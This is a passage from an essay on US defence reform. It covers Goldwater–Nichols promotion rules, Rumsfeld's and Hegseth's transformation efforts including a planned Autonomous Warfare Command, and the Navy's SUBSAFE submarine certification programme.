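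The last fight was over promotions. According to Locher, the services understood that if they kept full control of promotions and assignments, little would change whatever else Congress enacted. In the Navy, joint duty was known as the "kiss of death" for a career. General George Crist, who led the command for the Middle East, testified that none of the officers in the roughly one thousand posts on his headquarters staff had volunteered to be there.

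Congress therefore required officers to serve a full tour in a joint post before becoming a general or admiral. It also set promotion goals for lower ranks, to stop the services from sending their weaker officers to joint posts or punishing good ones for going. One goal covered joint specialists, the officers with both joint education and joint experience. If a service promoted 60 percent of the eligible officers who had worked at its own headquarters, for example, it was supposed to promote at least 60 percent of its joint specialists.

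### How the services complied

On 24 April 1987, less than seven months after the Act became law, the department asked Congress to change the personnel rules. GAO's *Joint Officer Management* lists the proposals, which covered the length of joint tours, the promotion goals and counting certain posts inside an officer's own department as joint. Congress agreed to some additional waivers.

GAO's *Military Personnel* (2002) has the best figures on what followed the act. The defence secretary could waive the joint tour for five groups of officers. Some of these exemptions, such as those for doctors, chaplains and certain scientists, were easy to defend. The broadest let him promote any officer without the tour "for the good of the service".

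In fiscal year 1995, nine years after the Act, 49 percent of new generals and admirals received their first star with some kind of waiver. The share fell to 20 percent in 1999, then rose to about one in four in 2001. Good-of-the-service waivers fell from 25 in 1995 to three in 1999, and a year later the secretary capped them at 10 percent of promotions. From 1989 to 2001, these waivers accounted for 185 of 1,658 promotions. The department called the one-in-four figure misleading because it mixed doctors with officers who might command in war. The objection was fair, but the department could not give GAO a breakdown by type of waiver.

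The promotion goals perversely led the services to be selective about whom they designated as joint specialists. The services had to promote specialists at the same rate as their headquarters officers, which was easier if they designated only officers likely to be promoted. The department had just over 12,000 specialists in 1990 and lost 56 percent of them by 1997. In 2002, about 2,700 officers met the conditions for the title but did not have it.

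This left too few specialists for the jobs that needed them. The department was supposed to fill its 808 critical joint posts with specialists, but in 2001 specialists held only 331 of them, or 41 percent. Non-specialists held most of the others under waivers, and the rest were vacant. Under a looser rule, specialists or officers nominated to become specialists were supposed to hold about half of all joint posts. The department reached 72 percent, but more than four fifths of the officers it counted were nominees.

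The services also differed from one another, as GAO's figures show.

| Service | First stars given on good-of-the-service waivers, 1995–2000 | Years from 1988 to 2001 in which it met the goal for promoting officers in ordinary joint posts to colonel or Navy captain | Unfilled places at the joint staff college, 1996–2001 | New generals or admirals in 2001 who fell short of the full specialist standard |
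|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | One waiver in all | 10 of 14 | None | 18 of 43 |
| Army | 17% | 2 of 14 | 11% | 18 of 40 |
| Marine Corps | 19% | 6 of 14 | 4% | 3 of 8 |
| Navy | 13% | None | 15% | 19 of 33 |

The officers in the last column had not broken the law, since Congress did not require the full standard for promotion to one-star rank until fiscal 2008. The Navy, which had fought the bill hardest, missed its goal for new captains every year. But the Army, whose chief had supported reform in 1982, did only slightly better.

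Even so, officers' attitudes had changed a good deal since Crist testified. GAO surveyed more than 500 officers in joint posts and spoke with a similar number. It did not pick them at random, and officers already in joint jobs may think better of such jobs than others do. The officers said they expected a joint assignment and accepted it willingly, and 51 percent called it a defined part of their career path. Many did not want the specialist title, though, because they feared it would bring a second and third joint tour and keep them away from their own service too long.

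### Did the Act win the Gulf War?

Admirals and generals who served under the Act have mostly praised it. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, told the Senate that its clear lines of authority had produced "a much more effective fighting force". Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time, said that the Act "deserves a great deal of the credit" for better joint operations. The Act had given both men's posts more power, which is a reason to discount their praise a little, but they also knew first-hand how that power worked in a war.

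The promotion rule can explain very little of the victory in the Gulf War. The war began just over four years after the Act passed, when most senior commanders had made their careers under the old system. If the Act helped, it was through the chain of command, which gave Schwarzkopf authority over his forces that the American commander for Europe had lacked in Beirut. This effect is plausible but hard to separate from other causes. The Army had rebuilt itself after Vietnam for this kind of battle, and Iraq gave the coalition more than five months to assemble. The command arrangements were much the same in Iraq after 2003, but they did not make up for the loss of the counterinsurgency doctrine that the Army had dropped.

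Opinion on the Act was still divided around its tenth anniversary. Lovelace, a professor writing for the Army's Strategic Studies Institute, concluded that the country had benefited but the department had not finished carrying out the Act. Mackubin Owens of the Naval War College thought its contributions "marginal at best" and warned that unintended consequences might eventually outweigh them.

Critics mainly feared a loss of civilian control. Lehman thought the Joint Staff was becoming more like the old German general staff, and the historian Richard Kohn worried more broadly about civilian authority over the military. Locher concedes part of this. He writes that by 2001 the Joint Staff was much more capable than the defence secretary's staff, partly because the secretary's staff had become weaker. He gives the Act a B-minus for strengthening civilian authority.

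The complaint that the Act added staff also has some merit. The number of joint posts rose about 11 percent, from 8,217 in 1988 to 9,146 in 2001, while the officer corps shrank. GAO attributes changes in the number to new missions and reorganisations, so the Act may not have caused the growth. But Congress had also ordered cuts in the Pentagon's headquarters, and fifteen years later Locher found the Pentagon "choking on bureaucracy".

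His other grades are an A for military advice, for the regional commanders and for operations, a C+ for the management of joint officers, and a D for both the use of resources and general administration. The low grades are more convincing than the high ones because he helped write the law and would be expected to mark it generously. The Act did best where Congress took a power from one official and gave it to another. It did less well where Congress only told the department to plan or manage better, because no official was given new responsibility for the work and a reason to insist on it.

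### Amendments, and the changes since 2025

The department kept asking for relief from the Act's requirements. Brown's *Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* (2000) describes proposals to replace the specialist title and drop the promotion comparisons. In 2002, officials told GAO that parts of the Act were "impediments".

In December 2001 Congress decided that most new generals and admirals would need joint education as well as a joint tour from fiscal 2008. But it also lowered the promotion goal for specialists for three years, so that the services had to match only the average rate for comparable officers, not the rate at headquarters. The U.S. Code's *Promotion Policy Objectives for Joint Officers* still has a similar comparison in 2026.

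In 2008 Congress rewrote the promotion rule around a new title, the "joint qualified officer". An officer normally earns it through joint education plus either a full joint tour or other experience that shows the same mastery. Under the U.S. Code, the defence secretary sets the regulations on what counts as such experience, and so has more discretion than under the original rule.

The Senate Armed Services Committee began a review of the whole Act in November 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols and the Evolution of Officer Joint Professional Military Education (JPME)* (2016). The Service's *Goldwater-Nichols at 30* (2016) found that most observers favoured a thorough review. The review left the promotion rule unchanged. The U.S. Code lists no amendments to the rule between 2008 and 2021, when Congress added the newly created Space Force.

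Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has added to the rule without replacing it. On 20 May 2026 he ordered the services to make "joint warfighting ability" a criterion for promotion. His memorandum did not define the term, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), which quoted an Air Force engine mechanic who wondered how it could apply to him. A second memorandum created a test for colonels and Navy captains who are candidates for one-star rank.

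The Pentagon's new test for officers seeking their first star will add to the existing promotion process, according to Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026). Each service has its own version, and some include a wargame against an AI opponent. The first candidates are due to take the test between February and June 2027, but the Pentagon has not decided how much the results will count.

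Hegseth is also changing joint education. ExecutiveGov's *Pete Hegseth Orders Professional Military Education Reforms* describes a new compulsory course that the Joint Chiefs are to set up for officers between the middle and senior levels of military schooling.

Hegseth's cuts to senior posts could matter more. AP's *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals* reports that he wants to remove a fifth of roughly 800 general and admiral posts by 1 January 2027. If many of those posts are in joint headquarters, the regional commanders may have fewer senior officers. A month before the deadline, neither Hegseth's office nor the services would say whether they were meeting the target, according to Myers's *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?* (2026).

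Some members of Congress object to how he has delayed promotions and removed senior officers. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes House and Senate bills that would require him to report certain removals within five days. The chairman still reviews the results of promotion boards that considered officers with joint qualifications or Joint Staff service.

### Why it has lasted

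The 1958 law had shown that a statute alone was not enough. It also strengthened the regional commanders, but it left the services in control of officers' careers, and the services did not want stronger commanders. Still, the Act's legal form mattered a great deal in its early years. Within months, the department wanted to loosen the personnel rules, but it had to ask Congress, which made some concessions but kept the basic requirement.

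War is a weaker explanation for why the Act lasted. Victory in the 1991 Gulf War gave the Act a good reputation, which probably discouraged attempts to repeal it. But the share of new generals and admirals with joint experience rose from 51 to 80 percent between 1995 and 1999, after the Gulf War and before the long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. War can also take officers away from joint training. When places at the joint staff college went unfilled, officials blamed the growing number of operations, and one feared that the war on terrorism would leave more places empty.

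The promotion rule best explains why behaviour changed, and the timing fits. Officers who were in mid-career when the Act passed were coming up for their first star in the late 1990s, and had had time to serve a joint tour. Locher credits these officers for the change and calls the department "indifferent" to the personnel provisions until shortly before he wrote. Rosen describes the same route to lasting change, except that here Congress opened the promotion path and the senior officers resisted it. The case also fits Patashnik's point about investments that people cannot easily reverse. By 2026 almost every serving general and admiral had risen under the rule, and those who had spent two or three years in a joint post had little reason to call it worthless.

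But a career incentive can get officers into joint posts without making them good at joint work. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that people can treat the requirement as "box checking". Hegseth's test is meant to measure the skill itself and may be the better idea. So far, however, it is set out only in memoranda, while the joint requirement is set by statute.

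## Transformation led by a defence secretary: Rumsfeld in 2001 and Hegseth in 2026

Congress passed the Goldwater–Nichols Act over a defence secretary's objections, whereas Donald Rumsfeld, who became secretary for the second time in January 2001, and Pete Hegseth, who took the post in January 2025, led reforms themselves. A secretary can start faster than Congress, but he works mostly through memoranda, appointments and budget requests, which pass to his successor. Enough time has passed to see what happened to Rumsfeld's agenda under his successors, but it is too early to tell for Hegseth's. Hegseth has borrowed openly from Rumsfeld's agenda, and began his November 2025 speech on purchasing reform with Rumsfeld's own words from 2001.

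### What Rumsfeld wanted

Rumsfeld called his programme "transformation". He thought the forces that had won the Cold War were too heavy and too slow to reach a crisis, and wanted smaller ones that relied on speed, precision and information. Much of the theory came from Arthur Cebrowski, a retired vice admiral who had helped develop the idea of network-centric warfare. Its advocates argued that if sensors, commanders and weapons shared one data network, a small force could find the enemy first and strike before the enemy got close. Such a force would need less armour and fewer troops, so it could deploy sooner.

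New equipment was only part of transformation. In a speech in January 2002, Rumsfeld described American special forces in Afghanistan who combined mostly existing methods and equipment in a new way, riding horses beside local militia and calling in air strikes from old bombers carrying satellite-guided bombs.

Rumsfeld set up study panels in 2001 to promote transformation. That October he created the Office of Force Transformation and put Cebrowski in charge, reporting directly to the top of the department. In 2003 he issued planning guidance that made the services write regular transformation roadmaps. He also used Joint Forces Command in Virginia to run experiments, and he interviewed candidates for the most senior posts himself. In 2003 he passed over the Army's serving generals and brought Peter Schoomaker, a former special operations commander, out of retirement to lead the service.

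### The resistance before and after September 2001

The panels made enemies before they produced anything, because the service chiefs and Congress largely had to guess what the panels would recommend. Officers heard that the Army might lose two of its ten active divisions. In June 2001 the department announced that it would retire 33 of its 93 B-1 bombers, and members of Congress from Georgia, Kansas and Idaho, where bases would lose their aircraft, fought the plan. By late summer newspapers were speculating that Rumsfeld would be the first cabinet member to leave. On 10 September, the day before hijackers flew an airliner into the Pentagon, he told staff there that the department's bureaucracy was a serious threat to the country's security.

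The September 11 attacks gave Rumsfeld authority and a great deal of money, but the money also helped his opponents. He had planned to pay for new forces by cutting old ones. Once the budget was growing quickly, the department could afford both, and the services no longer had to give up much. The strategy review published at the end of September 2001 endorsed transformation but kept all ten army divisions. Most of the large weapons programmes of the 1990s also continued, which benefited the companies that built them.

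### An office, a gun and a family of vehicles

The Office of Force Transformation was small and had little money of its own. It sponsored experiments that the services had neglected, including cheap satellites that could be launched at short notice and a fast, shallow-draught boat called Stiletto. It also reviewed the services' roadmaps but could not make them buy anything. Cebrowski left in early 2005, already ill, and died that November. The department closed the office on 1 October 2006 and divided its work between the policy and acquisition staffs. Rumsfeld was still secretary and resigned the following month. An office that depends on one leader's attention can evidently close before he leaves, if his attention has moved to a war.

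Crusader was a self-propelled howitzer that the Army had spent about $2 billion developing and planned to buy for a total of about $11 billion. It could fire faster and farther than the gun it was meant to replace, but it weighed about 40 tons even after a redesign, and Rumsfeld thought it was designed for the wrong kind of war. When word of the cancellation spread in spring 2002, Army staff sent Congress talking points suggesting the decision would lead to soldiers' deaths. An official in the Army's legislative office resigned over the affair. Members of Congress from Oklahoma, where the contractor planned to assemble the gun, fought the cancellation.

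Rumsfeld got Crusader cancelled, and it was never revived. But Congress moved much of the money to a lighter gun, and Crusader's maker, United Defense, got the work. This probably made the cancellation easier to accept for the company and its supporters in Congress. The lighter gun then became part of Future Combat Systems, and the department cancelled it in 2009. The Army still uses modernised versions of the M109, a howitzer that entered service in the 1960s. Getting a replacement built is much harder than cancelling a programme, but a cancellation is among the most durable things a secretary can do, because a successor would have to find the money and rebuild the team to reverse it.

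Future Combat Systems was the Army's own plan for transformation. It grew out of General Eric Shinseki's 1999 goal, as Army chief of staff, of putting a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. The programme combined 18 kinds of vehicles, drones, robots, sensors and launchers on a single network. The crewed vehicles were to weigh less than 20 tons, against roughly 70 for an Abrams tank, so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them. Their crews would survive mainly by knowing where the enemy was and shooting first.

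The Pentagon let the programme enter full development in May 2003, when most of its critical technologies were still immature. Boeing and its partner SAIC managed it for the Army and helped choose the subcontractors. The estimated total cost rose from about $92 billion in 2003 to about $160 billion in 2006, and the Pentagon's independent cost analysts put it above $200 billion. The planned software almost tripled, to about 95 million lines of code. The vehicles also grew too heavy for the C-130, largely because designers kept adding protection.

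The war in Iraq had meanwhile undermined the central assumption. A network that can locate a column of tanks could not reliably find a bomb buried under a road, and a light vehicle gave its crew little protection from the blast. Robert Gates, who had made heavily armoured MRAPs his priority, announced in April 2009 that he would cancel the crewed vehicles. He objected that the designs did not adequately reflect what the Army had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that the plan included no role for the MRAPs. The department formally ended the programme that June, after spending about $18 billion. Gates tried to save the network and some of the smaller equipment, but the Army dropped most of it within two years.

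Future Combat Systems had suppliers in some 40 states, which is supposed to give a programme enough political support to survive. Contractors wanted it to continue, but no soldiers in the field relied on it because it had no finished vehicle in service when Gates acted.

### What outlasted Rumsfeld

Drones and special operations forces both grew substantially and stayed large. The department owned fewer than 200 drones in 2002 and about 7,500 by 2010, although most of the later ones were small, hand-launched models. GAO counted about 43,000 authorised military posts in special operations in 2001 and about 63,000 in 2014. Rumsfeld pushed for more drones and more special operations forces, and his last big strategy review, in 2006, called for increasing the number of Special Forces battalions by a third.

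Rumsfeld started neither the arming of drones nor Special Operations Command. The Air Force had begun work on arming the Predator drone before he took office. Congress had created the command in the 1980s, against the wishes of most of the military leadership, and had given it its own budget. Rumsfeld's agenda added permission and some early money. The wars added daily demand from commanders, who wanted to watch a road for 20 hours or raid a house the same night, and who complained when they could not. Gates still had to press the Air Force for more drones in 2008, seven years after Rumsfeld's transformation effort began.

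The parts of the agenda that were not needed for the wars fared badly. Rumsfeld had wanted fewer soldiers, but in January 2007, a month after Rumsfeld left office, Gates proposed adding 65,000 to the Army and 27,000 to the Marine Corps. Joint Forces Command closed in 2011. The parts that survived seem to have done so because of the wars, and the agenda's main contribution seems to have been to have the ideas ready. That mattered, but it would have left little behind in a decade of peace.

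One of Rumsfeld's reforms did not last even though it had a statute behind it. In 2003 Congress authorised a new personnel system for the department's civilian staff, which tied pay more closely to performance and gave managers more freedom. Unions fought it in court and in Congress, and it was repealed in 2009, after the Democrats had won both Congress and the White House. Goldwater–Nichols had support from both parties and gave officers a reason to comply, whereas many of the people who worked under this system wanted it abolished.

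### Hegseth's overhaul of purchasing

On 7 November 2025 Hegseth told defence executives that the Pentagon would rebuild the way it buys weapons. He renamed the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System. New officials called portfolio acquisition executives would each control a group of related programmes, and could trade cost, performance and schedule against one another without seeking approval for every change. Hegseth wanted more commercial products, more competition between suppliers, and adequate equipment now rather than perfect equipment later. He had already ordered an end to the slow joint process for approving requirements.

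Congress passed similar reforms in the NDAA for fiscal 2026, so some of the change is now in statute and would survive a new memorandum. It is less clear whether the change has affected behaviour. The Senate Armed Services Committee put measures into its fiscal 2027 draft to hold the department accountable for carrying out the reform. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the past year's relations between Congress and the Pentagon as full of public disagreement and frustration.

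### Project Agincourt

Hegseth made his most ambitious proposal on 30 September 2026, in a speech to junior officers and enlisted troops at Quantico, Virginia. He announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, that would spread drones and robots through all the services. According to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*, he called this the fastest peacetime transformation in modern military history. The word "peacetime" is doubtful, because the administration has asked Congress in the same year for $67 billion to pay for operations against Iran.

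The command does not exist yet. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth named after the English victory of 1415, is the year-long effort to create it. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who was running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They run it from a Pentagon office for unmanned systems that was about three months old when Hegseth spoke.

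West and Strasiser set their deadlines in a one-page memorandum of 30 November. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the services were to receive directions on robotics careers by 4 December. The project's leaders are to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of the year and send the president a name for its commander by 7 January 2027. They want the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

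The two men also promise to change how the department buys equipment. In a letter of 19 October, described by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, they wrote that the department would use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop. Regional commanders could choose their own mix of equipment, since a war in the Pacific would differ from one in Europe. "We will not replace one bureaucracy with another," they added. The letter gave no date for the start of operational testing.

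Hegseth seems to have noticed what Rumsfeld's transformation office lacked. He said at Quantico that civilian leaders can supply direction and urgency, but "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* also quotes him as saying that specialists in autonomous warfare need "institutional knowledge and career paths". Stephen Rosen, who thinks promotions make military change last, would probably recommend much the same. The day after Hegseth spoke, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, larger career fields for robotics, and a portfolio acquisition executive for autonomy.

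Another of Hegseth's initiatives, Project Meridian, looks more like Rumsfeld's study panels. It is to describe the future of war in a report due on 28 January 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, its leaders are Elon Musk of SpaceX, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, who founded the drone maker Anduril. While Rumsfeld faced contractors who profited from the old programmes, Hegseth has given a prominent role to men whose companies could profit from the new ones, which may help his agenda last whether or not it works.

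### What a memorandum can do

Some news reports say Congress must approve the command, but the National Law Review, a legal news site, points out that the president can set up a combatant command under existing law, provided that he notifies Congress within 60 days. Trump did so when he re-established Space Command in 2019. However, the president cannot install a four-star commander without the Senate's consent, and only Congress can appropriate money. Congress would probably also have to legislate to give the command its own budget and purchasing powers, like those of Special Operations Command.

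| Step | Who can take it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An office to plan the command and advise on drone spending | The secretary, by memorandum | At work |
| New careers in robotics | The secretary and the services | Directions to the services due by 4 December |
| The command itself | The president | Planned for October 2027 |
| A four-star commander | The president, with the Senate's consent | Choice due to reach the president by 7 January |
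| Its own budget line and purchasing powers | Congress, in all likelihood | In a Senate committee's draft, with limited purchasing powers |
| Money for drones in quantity | Congress | Unsettled |

Even without the rest, the memorandum lets West's office coordinate spending on autonomous systems, recommend moving money between programmes, and try out the new purchasing process. But the services keep most of the funds and sign most of the contracts. If Congress doesn't legislate, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would get the command started, but the next secretary could withdraw those powers with another memorandum.

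Commands with a headquarters and a four-star general have also been merged or closed. Rumsfeld merged the original Space Command, then 17 years old, into Strategic Command in 2002, and Gates later had Joint Forces Command closed, although it had a four-star commander. Special Operations Command, which has a statute and a budget line, has not been merged or closed.

### The Senate's version

Senators had proposed a similar command more than three months before Hegseth's speech. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft NDAA for 2027 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to conduct operational tests. The testing authority is notable because Hegseth had already cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office. Committee staff blamed the failures of Replicator, a Biden-era drone programme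 that the Pentagon dissolved in 2025, partly on buying drones without a plan for getting trained units to commanders. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) quotes a committee staff member who expected the work to move back to the services "sometime in the future". The command's sponsors therefore may not want it to be permanent. They hope to change what the services do and then hand the work back to them, so closing the headquarters could be a sign of success.

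It is unclear how binding the provision would be, because the committee's summary refers to "permitting" the command, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a mandate to create it.

The Air & Space Forces Association, which lobbies for the Air Force, opposes the provision under either reading. Its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) argues that the people who design crewed aircraft, submarines and armoured vehicles should also develop the drones that will work with them. It quotes David Deptula, a retired general, who fears that a separate command would put a new boundary between the drones and the commanders responsible for the battle. The association has an interest in keeping aircraft under the Air Force, but analysts with no such interest make a related point. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute,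 a think tank that favours military restraint, told the institute's magazine, Responsible Statecraft, that many robots will become part of a soldier's personal kit, which is poorly suited to central control. The objection has force, since nobody has proposed a separate command for rifles, which are also personal kit. But the services have been responsible for drones all along, and Gates's experience in 2008 suggests that they do not always act quickly.

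The bill's progress has depended mostly on issues other than drones. A Senate motion to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate's Democratic leader cited military action against Iran and the size of the bill. Eight days after the vote, the House passed its own NDAA, which did not include the command. By late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were negotiating a joint text, and Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it together with the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Democrats take over both chambers in January. If the current Congress ends without a final NDAA, the provision lapses and its sponsors must start again.

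### The danger of being slow

Supporters of these changes have a strong argument, partly about safety. People usually count the risks of fielding a weapon too early, when it may fail or kill the wrong person and prompt an inquiry, but nobody traces the deaths of soldiers using old equipment to the committee that delayed its replacement. The Marines' long wait for MRAPs is the obvious example. Hegseth said at Quantico, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. If that is even roughly right, an army that takes five years to approve a small drone, or a defence against one, is endangering its own troops.

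Lawmakers who distrust Hegseth's budget methods share the concern. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators complain about delays in buying new technology and applying lessons from recent battlefields.

The argument doesn't show that every quick decision is good. Future Combat Systems entered development before its technology was ready, and the Army waited six years for vehicles that never came. The MRAP progressed quickly once Gates took it up because its hull was a proven design. Useful speed seems to come from buying equipment that already works, trying it with real units and dropping what fails. West and Strasiser promise almost exactly that in their October letter, but the promise would be more credible with a test schedule.

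### What the first budget and the next secretary would show

Project Agincourt is two months old and the purchasing overhaul is about a year old, so it is too early to tell whether either will last. The secretary who started them is still in office.

Funding will provide the earliest evidence, and so far it is discouraging. The administration put $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance programme into a separate $350 billion package, which Republicans could pass through reconciliation, a procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the new command's start-up money also depends on that package. By late November the package had little chance of passing, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

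The Senate's appropriators instead offered $6.2 billion in the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is less than an eighth of what the administration wanted for drones alone, and it must also cover defences against drones. The senators argued that progress depends on steady yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it. The fate of the MRAPs, bought mostly with emergency money, suggests they have a point. A small regular budget may do more for the command's survival than a large single payment, though it will buy far fewer drones.

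Congress has not settled even the smaller sum. Stopgap funding runs out on 11 December, and negotiators were discussing another of about three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Stopgaps normally continue existing programmes and do not let departments start new ones.

The budget request for fiscal 2028, due in early 2027, will be the first that Hegseth's staff have prepared since he announced the command. If it lists drones as a regular expense, and the Army or Navy has given up something it values to pay for them, the services are probably taking the agenda seriously. If most of the money is again in a special package, the services have risked very little.

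West and Strasiser report directly to Hegseth, as Cebrowski did to Rumsfeld's top team, and a new secretary could quickly end that arrangement. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a command that opens on schedule would have less than 16 months under the president who wanted it. By then it might have a confirmed commander, a budget line and a few thousand people in robotics jobs, or only a name and some borrowed staff. The Trump administration dissolved the Replicator programme but turned it into another drone office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which suggests that drone work would continue in either case.

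The effect on careers will take longer to judge. A lieutenant who chooses robotics in 2027 will not normally be a candidate for colonel until the late 2040s, but promotion boards will decide much sooner whether the first such officers become majors. Those decisions should indicate better than anything in the founding memorandum whether the services want these specialists.

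## Safety certification of US submarines and of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft

Rumsfeld and Hegseth both wanted the armed forces to move faster, but the engineers who certify submarines and aircraft often have to slow them down. Certification is the formal decision that a machine meets its safety requirements, and without it the machine stays in dock or on the ground. The US Navy has certified its submarines under the same programme since 1963. The programme weakened in the 1980s, but the Navy repaired it before another submarine sank. The British system for keeping military aircraft safe weakened after 1998, and Britain repaired it only after a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing everyone on board.

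### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, a new nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. (This Sullivan oversaw ship design and engineering for the Navy. The one who testified about MRAPs worked for GAO.)

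Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 20 of the tested joints, or 14 percent, were below standard. If the rest failed at the same rate, Thresher may have had more than 400 substandard joints.

The Navy believes that at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could still try to surface by forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air. But the air was too moist, and ice probably formed in the pipes and choked the flow. The tanks emptied too slowly to offset the weight of the water coming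 in.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *What Did the Thresher Disaster Court of Inquiry Find*, Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, testified that every aspect of Thresher's 1961 deep-dive procedure was unsafe. He had it changed before he went on that dive.

### What SUBSAFE certifies

The Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE, less than two months after the sinking. A Navy bureau issued the certification rules in a letter of 20 December 1963, changed them 37 times over the next 11 years, and turned them into a manual in 1974. Rules issued by letter or manual are among the easiest to undo, so SUBSAFE's legal form can't explain why it has lasted more than 60 years.

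The programme covers only keeping water out of the submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Separate programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. For each submarine, a set of books defines the "SUBSAFE boundary", which contains every structure, system and component that matters for those two purposes. Workers are responsible for knowing whether a job falls inside it.

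Inside the boundary, the Navy certifies the design, materials, fabrication and testing. It accepts only "objective quality evidence", meaning specific records made during the work, such as weld forms, pressure test results, records of how mechanical parts were assembled, and any waivers. The worker signs to confirm that the job met the requirements, someone independent reviews the record, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the submarine.

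Sullivan told Congress that without this evidence there is no basis for certification, however well the work was done, so even a perfect weld doesn't count if its form is missing. This rule is expensive and must sometimes seem absurd to welders, but it means a submarine doesn't go to sea when nobody knows whether a part is sound.

Certification must also remain valid after repairs. Anyone who opens up a certified system must follow a procedure called re-entry control, which records who authorised the work, who did it and who tested it afterwards. The Navy inspects critical equipment at fixed intervals to see whether age or use has degraded it.

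### Who can say no

The Navy divides responsibility for a submarine among three separate offices. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance, and must comply with SUBSAFE. The technical authority sets the engineering standards and decides on exceptions to them. The submarine safety office runs SUBSAFE and audits the organisations that do the work.

Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with representatives of the other two offices present. Any of them can stop the process until a problem is resolved. After the trials, the submarine undergoes another review before it may operate without restrictions.

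The technical authority is kept separate because even an honest programme manager who is six months late will be tempted to judge a doubtful joint good enough. He hears about the delay every day and may never see the joint fail. SUBSAFE allows waivers, but an engineer who doesn't manage the schedule has to identify the risk and accept responsibility for it.

There are two main types of audit. A certification audit examines one submarine at the end of its construction or a major overhaul. The auditors check samples of the records and the installed equipment. A functional audit examines an organisation, including its procedures and the work going on that day. The Navy audits private shipyards, its own yards, engineering offices, the fleet and its own headquarters. The yards and fleet must also audit themselves.

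Objective quality evidence protects well against forgetfulness and haste, but less well against a trusted person who lies, because auditors who work from samples depend heavily on honest records. A metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, which cast steel parts for submarine hulls, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests for about three decades. The castings had the paperwork they needed, and a colleague, rather than a Navy auditor, noticed the altered records. The metallurgist pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021.

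### The lapse of the 1980s

SUBSAFE also weakened without any fraud. In 1984 Navy headquarters ordered a full evaluation of the programme, and in September 1985 it set up the submarine safety office as an independent organisation. Audits found discrepancies, and several incidents raised doubts about the quality of SUBSAFE work. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a group of senior experts to visit submarine construction and repair sites. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the effort more urgent.

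The reviewers found that past success had made people complacent. Although the programme remained formally intact, staff had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements, and were generally lax about keeping submarines in their approved configuration. This decline came about two decades after Thresher sank, which is roughly how long Murray thought an officer corps would take to forget a war without deliberate teaching.

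In a later lecture, Sullivan described complacency as part of a cycle that ends in another tragedy, according to Naval Sea Systems Command, the Navy organisation responsible for building and maintaining ships. The Navy seems to have broken the cycle in the 1980s because people at headquarters looked for problems while submarines were still returning safely.

SUBSAFE had staffing problems too. In 1998 the command faced cuts and an ageing workforce, so it hired more than 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of 300. But five years later, Sullivan told Congress he was concerned about having enough people to oversee construction and maintenance.

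### What one loss in forty years can prove

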